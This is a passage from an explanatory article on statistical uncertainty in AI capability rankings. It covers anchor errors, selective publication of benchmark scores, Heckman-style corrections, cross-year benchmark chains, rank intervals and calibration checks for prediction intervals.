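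e − t·e_GPT-5 − (1 − t)·e_Sonnet,

which has a standard deviation of s√(1 + t² + (1 − t)²). With s = 1, this is 1.2 for an AI model at 140, 2.4 for one at 170 and 3.7 for one at 90.

Two AI models at 170 share the same anchor errors, so the standard error of their difference is only 1.4, less than that of either estimate. For the AI models at 90 and 170, the standard error of the difference is 5.8, more than that of either estimate, because an error in the gap between the anchors moves the two in opposite directions. The model at 170 is clearly better, but the size of its lead is uncertain, and that size is what matters for measuring progress over several years.

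### Missing and selected scores

An analyst can ignore missing scores if they are missing at random, but not if whether a score is missing depends on the score itself (missing not at random). Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, simulated tables of right and wrong answers with various patterns and rates of missing answers. Their ability estimates stayed accurate, but developers' selection of which scores to report may be stronger than in any of the simulations.

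Evidence that gaps are harmless is always indirect, because nobody has the missing scores to check against. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* dropped 181 of 4,576 AI models because their results were incomplete, after finding no link between the gaps and size, publication date or overall performance. That is reassuring, especially with only 4% of the models affected. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive writing, lacks only 1.15% of its outputs, but all the missing outputs come from three of its 18 AI models. Rescoring with only the complete scenarios moved seven AI models in the middle of the ranking, each within its published rank interval. This kind of check takes little work and would be informative for any benchmark table with enough complete cells.

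Developers' choice of what to publish is a more serious problem. Suppose an AI model's scores scatter around an expected 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its developer publishes only those above 0.5. The published scores average 0.58, which raises the capability estimate by 0.32 on benchmarks with a slope of 1. With ten such scores, the reported standard error would be about 0.13, so the estimate would be too high by two and a half standard errors. Further scores selected the same way would narrow the interval without reducing the error. The ranking suffers mainly when some developers are more selective than others. If all were equally selective, the fit would mostly underestimate the benchmarks' difficulty, and the ranking would hardly change.

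Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, calls public benchmark tables "missing-not-at-random panels" and tests a correction from econometrics. James Heckman's method fits one equation for whether a result appears and another for its value, and lets their errors correlate. In Howe's simulation with strong selection, ordinary 90% intervals contained only 64% of the true values in regions where data were rarely observed. The correction raised this to 89% when it included a variable that affects whether a result appears but not the result itself. Without such a variable, the corrected intervals contained only 40%. Howe had no such variable for the tables of Papers with Code, a collection of results from research papers, and in 8 of 13 fits the estimated correlation between the errors reached its limit of 1 or −1. Howe suggests page limits and dataset release dates as possible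 variables. Until someone shows that one of them works, results from independent testers are a better safeguard than a statistical correction.

Developers can also select among models before submitting a score. Yang and Chen cite a documented case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 and released the best. If all 27 were equally capable and their errors were independent, the winner's score would be too high by 2.0 standard errors on average. If their errors instead had a correlation of 0.92, the excess would be about 0.6 standard errors. Outsiders don't know the correlation and usually don't know the number of variants, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand at each assumed correlation.

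Taking the best of several settings has a similar effect. According to AIgazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method*, the ECI now uses each AI model's strongest result across settings such as reasoning modes. Some of the increase in scores is real, since more reasoning often helps. But if five settings were equally good and had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best score would be 0.023 too high on average. This bias would be larger for AI models tested in more settings, and a beta likelihood that treats each maximum as an ordinary score would not correct for it.

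### Comparisons across years

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes, so old and new AI models rarely share a benchmark that can distinguish them. They have to be compared indirectly, through a chain of benchmarks linked by AI models that were tested on neighbouring ones.

If benchmarks are spaced 2 units apart in difficulty, with slopes of 1 and a precision of 24, an AI model halfway between two neighbours has expected scores of 0.73 and 0.27. Its two scores estimate the gap in difficulty with a standard error of 0.64, which falls to 0.45 with two shared AI models and 0.24 with seven. Over a chain of four gaps, the standard error grows to 0.90 with two shared AI models per link and 0.48 with seven. Testing the newest AI models on more new benchmarks doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from the older links. The error shifts the estimates for all recent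 AI models together, so the differences between them are unaffected but their lead over the old ones is uncertain. Ho and colleagues name sufficient overlap as the main practical constraint on their method.

Trends in capability are even less certain. Ho and colleagues simulated capability growing at a steady pace and applied their method for detecting when the pace at least doubles. It wrongly detected a doubling in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. In the real data they found an acceleration by a factor of 1.95. Because the error rate is so high, the method can flag a possible acceleration for further study but provides only weak evidence that one occurred.

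### Can the leading AI models be ranked?

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* gives the most complete theory of confidence intervals for factor models with missing responses. It assumes that every cell in the response table is equally likely to be filled, but selective publication of benchmark scores violates this assumption. When the assumption holds, the method gives a confidence interval for each factor value, and for large tables these intervals are about as narrow as they would be if all the questions' parameters were known.

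Ranking many AI models requires wider intervals, because some comparisons will look significant by chance. The method repeatedly multiplies the residuals of the fit by random normal numbers, each time recording the largest standardised difference between any two AI models. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold. An AI model's best possible rank is one plus the number of AI models that beat it by more than the threshold. Its worst possible rank is the total number of AI models minus the number it beats by more than the threshold.

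In simulated tables of 2,000 test takers and 1,500 questions, the 95% rank intervals contained all the true ranks in every run, so they were wider than necessary. They spanned 590 positions on average with half the cells filled and 1,444 with a tenth filled. Intervals for the chance of a right answer in the empty cells were meant to contain all the true values at once in 95% of runs, but did so in 79.5% when a tenth of the cells were filled. Each test taker in those runs still had about 150 answers, whereas the AI models in Ho and colleagues' table have about seven scores each. The large-table theory gives little reason to trust intervals for such short rows.

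The application to language models used a complete set of right and wrong answers from 5,055 AI models to 858 questions. The fit had three factors, which the paper names quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. For each factor, the paper shows the five AI models with the highest estimates. All their rank intervals include first place, and many span dozens or hundreds of positions.

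That rules out a decisive ranking of the leading models, though it doesn't show that they are equally capable. The 5,055 AI models form 12.8 million pairs. A single planned comparison needs a difference of about 2 standard errors, but a simple correction for comparing all the pairs raises that to about 5.9. The bootstrap accounts for correlations between comparisons and can lower this threshold somewhat, but ranking all the models at once still requires large differences between them.

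Leaderboard rankings are still uncertain without that requirement. Yang and Chen tested each model's lead over the next one separately, for 395 open models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three of the 394 leads were statistically significant, even before any allowance for hidden variants, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Neighbours in such a long ranking are an extreme case. Larger gaps, like the one that gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% probability of being ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI, can still be clear if the statistical model is right.

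### Checking the intervals

Convergence checks like Epoch AI's show only whether the sampler has explored the statistical model properly. The usual way to test whether the resulting intervals are realistic is to hide some scores, refit the statistical model, and see how often the prediction intervals contain the hidden scores. Cai and colleagues did this for ten AI models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) uses a similar design to test point predictions, revealing an AI model's scores on between one and 15 benchmarks and predicting its other known scores. These tests can check predictions only against known scores, so success is weak evidence of accuracy on results that developers withheld.

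Coverage is the share of hidden scores that fall inside their intervals. With 100 independent hidden scores, correct 90% intervals will usually contain between 84 and 96 of them. Scores from the same AI model tend to fall outside their intervals together, so the actual range is wider.

A calibration plot shows coverage at many levels at once. The horizontal axis gives the nominal level of the interval, the vertical axis gives the observed coverage, and perfect intervals lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that too many scores fall outside, and points above it mean that the intervals are wider than necessary. The table gives the points for three invented cases with normally distributed errors:

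| Nominal level | Correct intervals | Real scatter 1.5 times the predicted | Predictions one standard deviation too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 33% |
| 80% | 80% | 61% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 74% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 83% |
| Share of scores below the predicted median | 50% | 50% | 84% |

The last two columns would look nearly the same on the plot, but the bottom row distinguishes them. This matters because one needs wider intervals and the other needs better predictions. More generally, an analyst can find where each hidden score falls within its predicted distribution. With an expected score of 0.5 and a precision of 24, an observed score of 0.60 is at the 84th percentile. Over many scores, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster at both ends, the predicted distributions are too narrow. If they cluster in the middle, the distributions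 are too wide, and if they cluster at one end, the predictions are biased.

Good overall coverage can hide errors that cancel out. In one of Howe's tests on house prices, a method with nominal 90% intervals covered 98% of the values in well-sampled regions and far fewer elsewhere. In the simulation without an outside variable, another version of the Heckman correction had an average error larger than the standard deviation of the noise, and it reached 85% coverage only because its intervals were very wide. Analysts of benchmark scores should therefore plot calibration separately for near-perfect scores, the newest AI models, developers' own reports, and independent runs.

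Intervals for capability can still be too narrow even when predictions of held-out scores pass their test, because nobody observes capability directly. Splitting the benchmarks into two halves gives a more direct check. The analyst keeps the difficulties and slopes from the full fit, estimates each AI model's capability from each half, and divides the difference by its standard error, √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If the intervals are the right width, the results should have a standard deviation of about 1 across AI models. If it is 1.5, the intervals should be about 50% wider. Putting all the mathematics benchmarks in one half makes the test stricter, because it also shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of subjects. About seven scores per AI model are too few to judge the interval for any single one, but a table of 179 AI models would show whether the intervals are generally too narrow.
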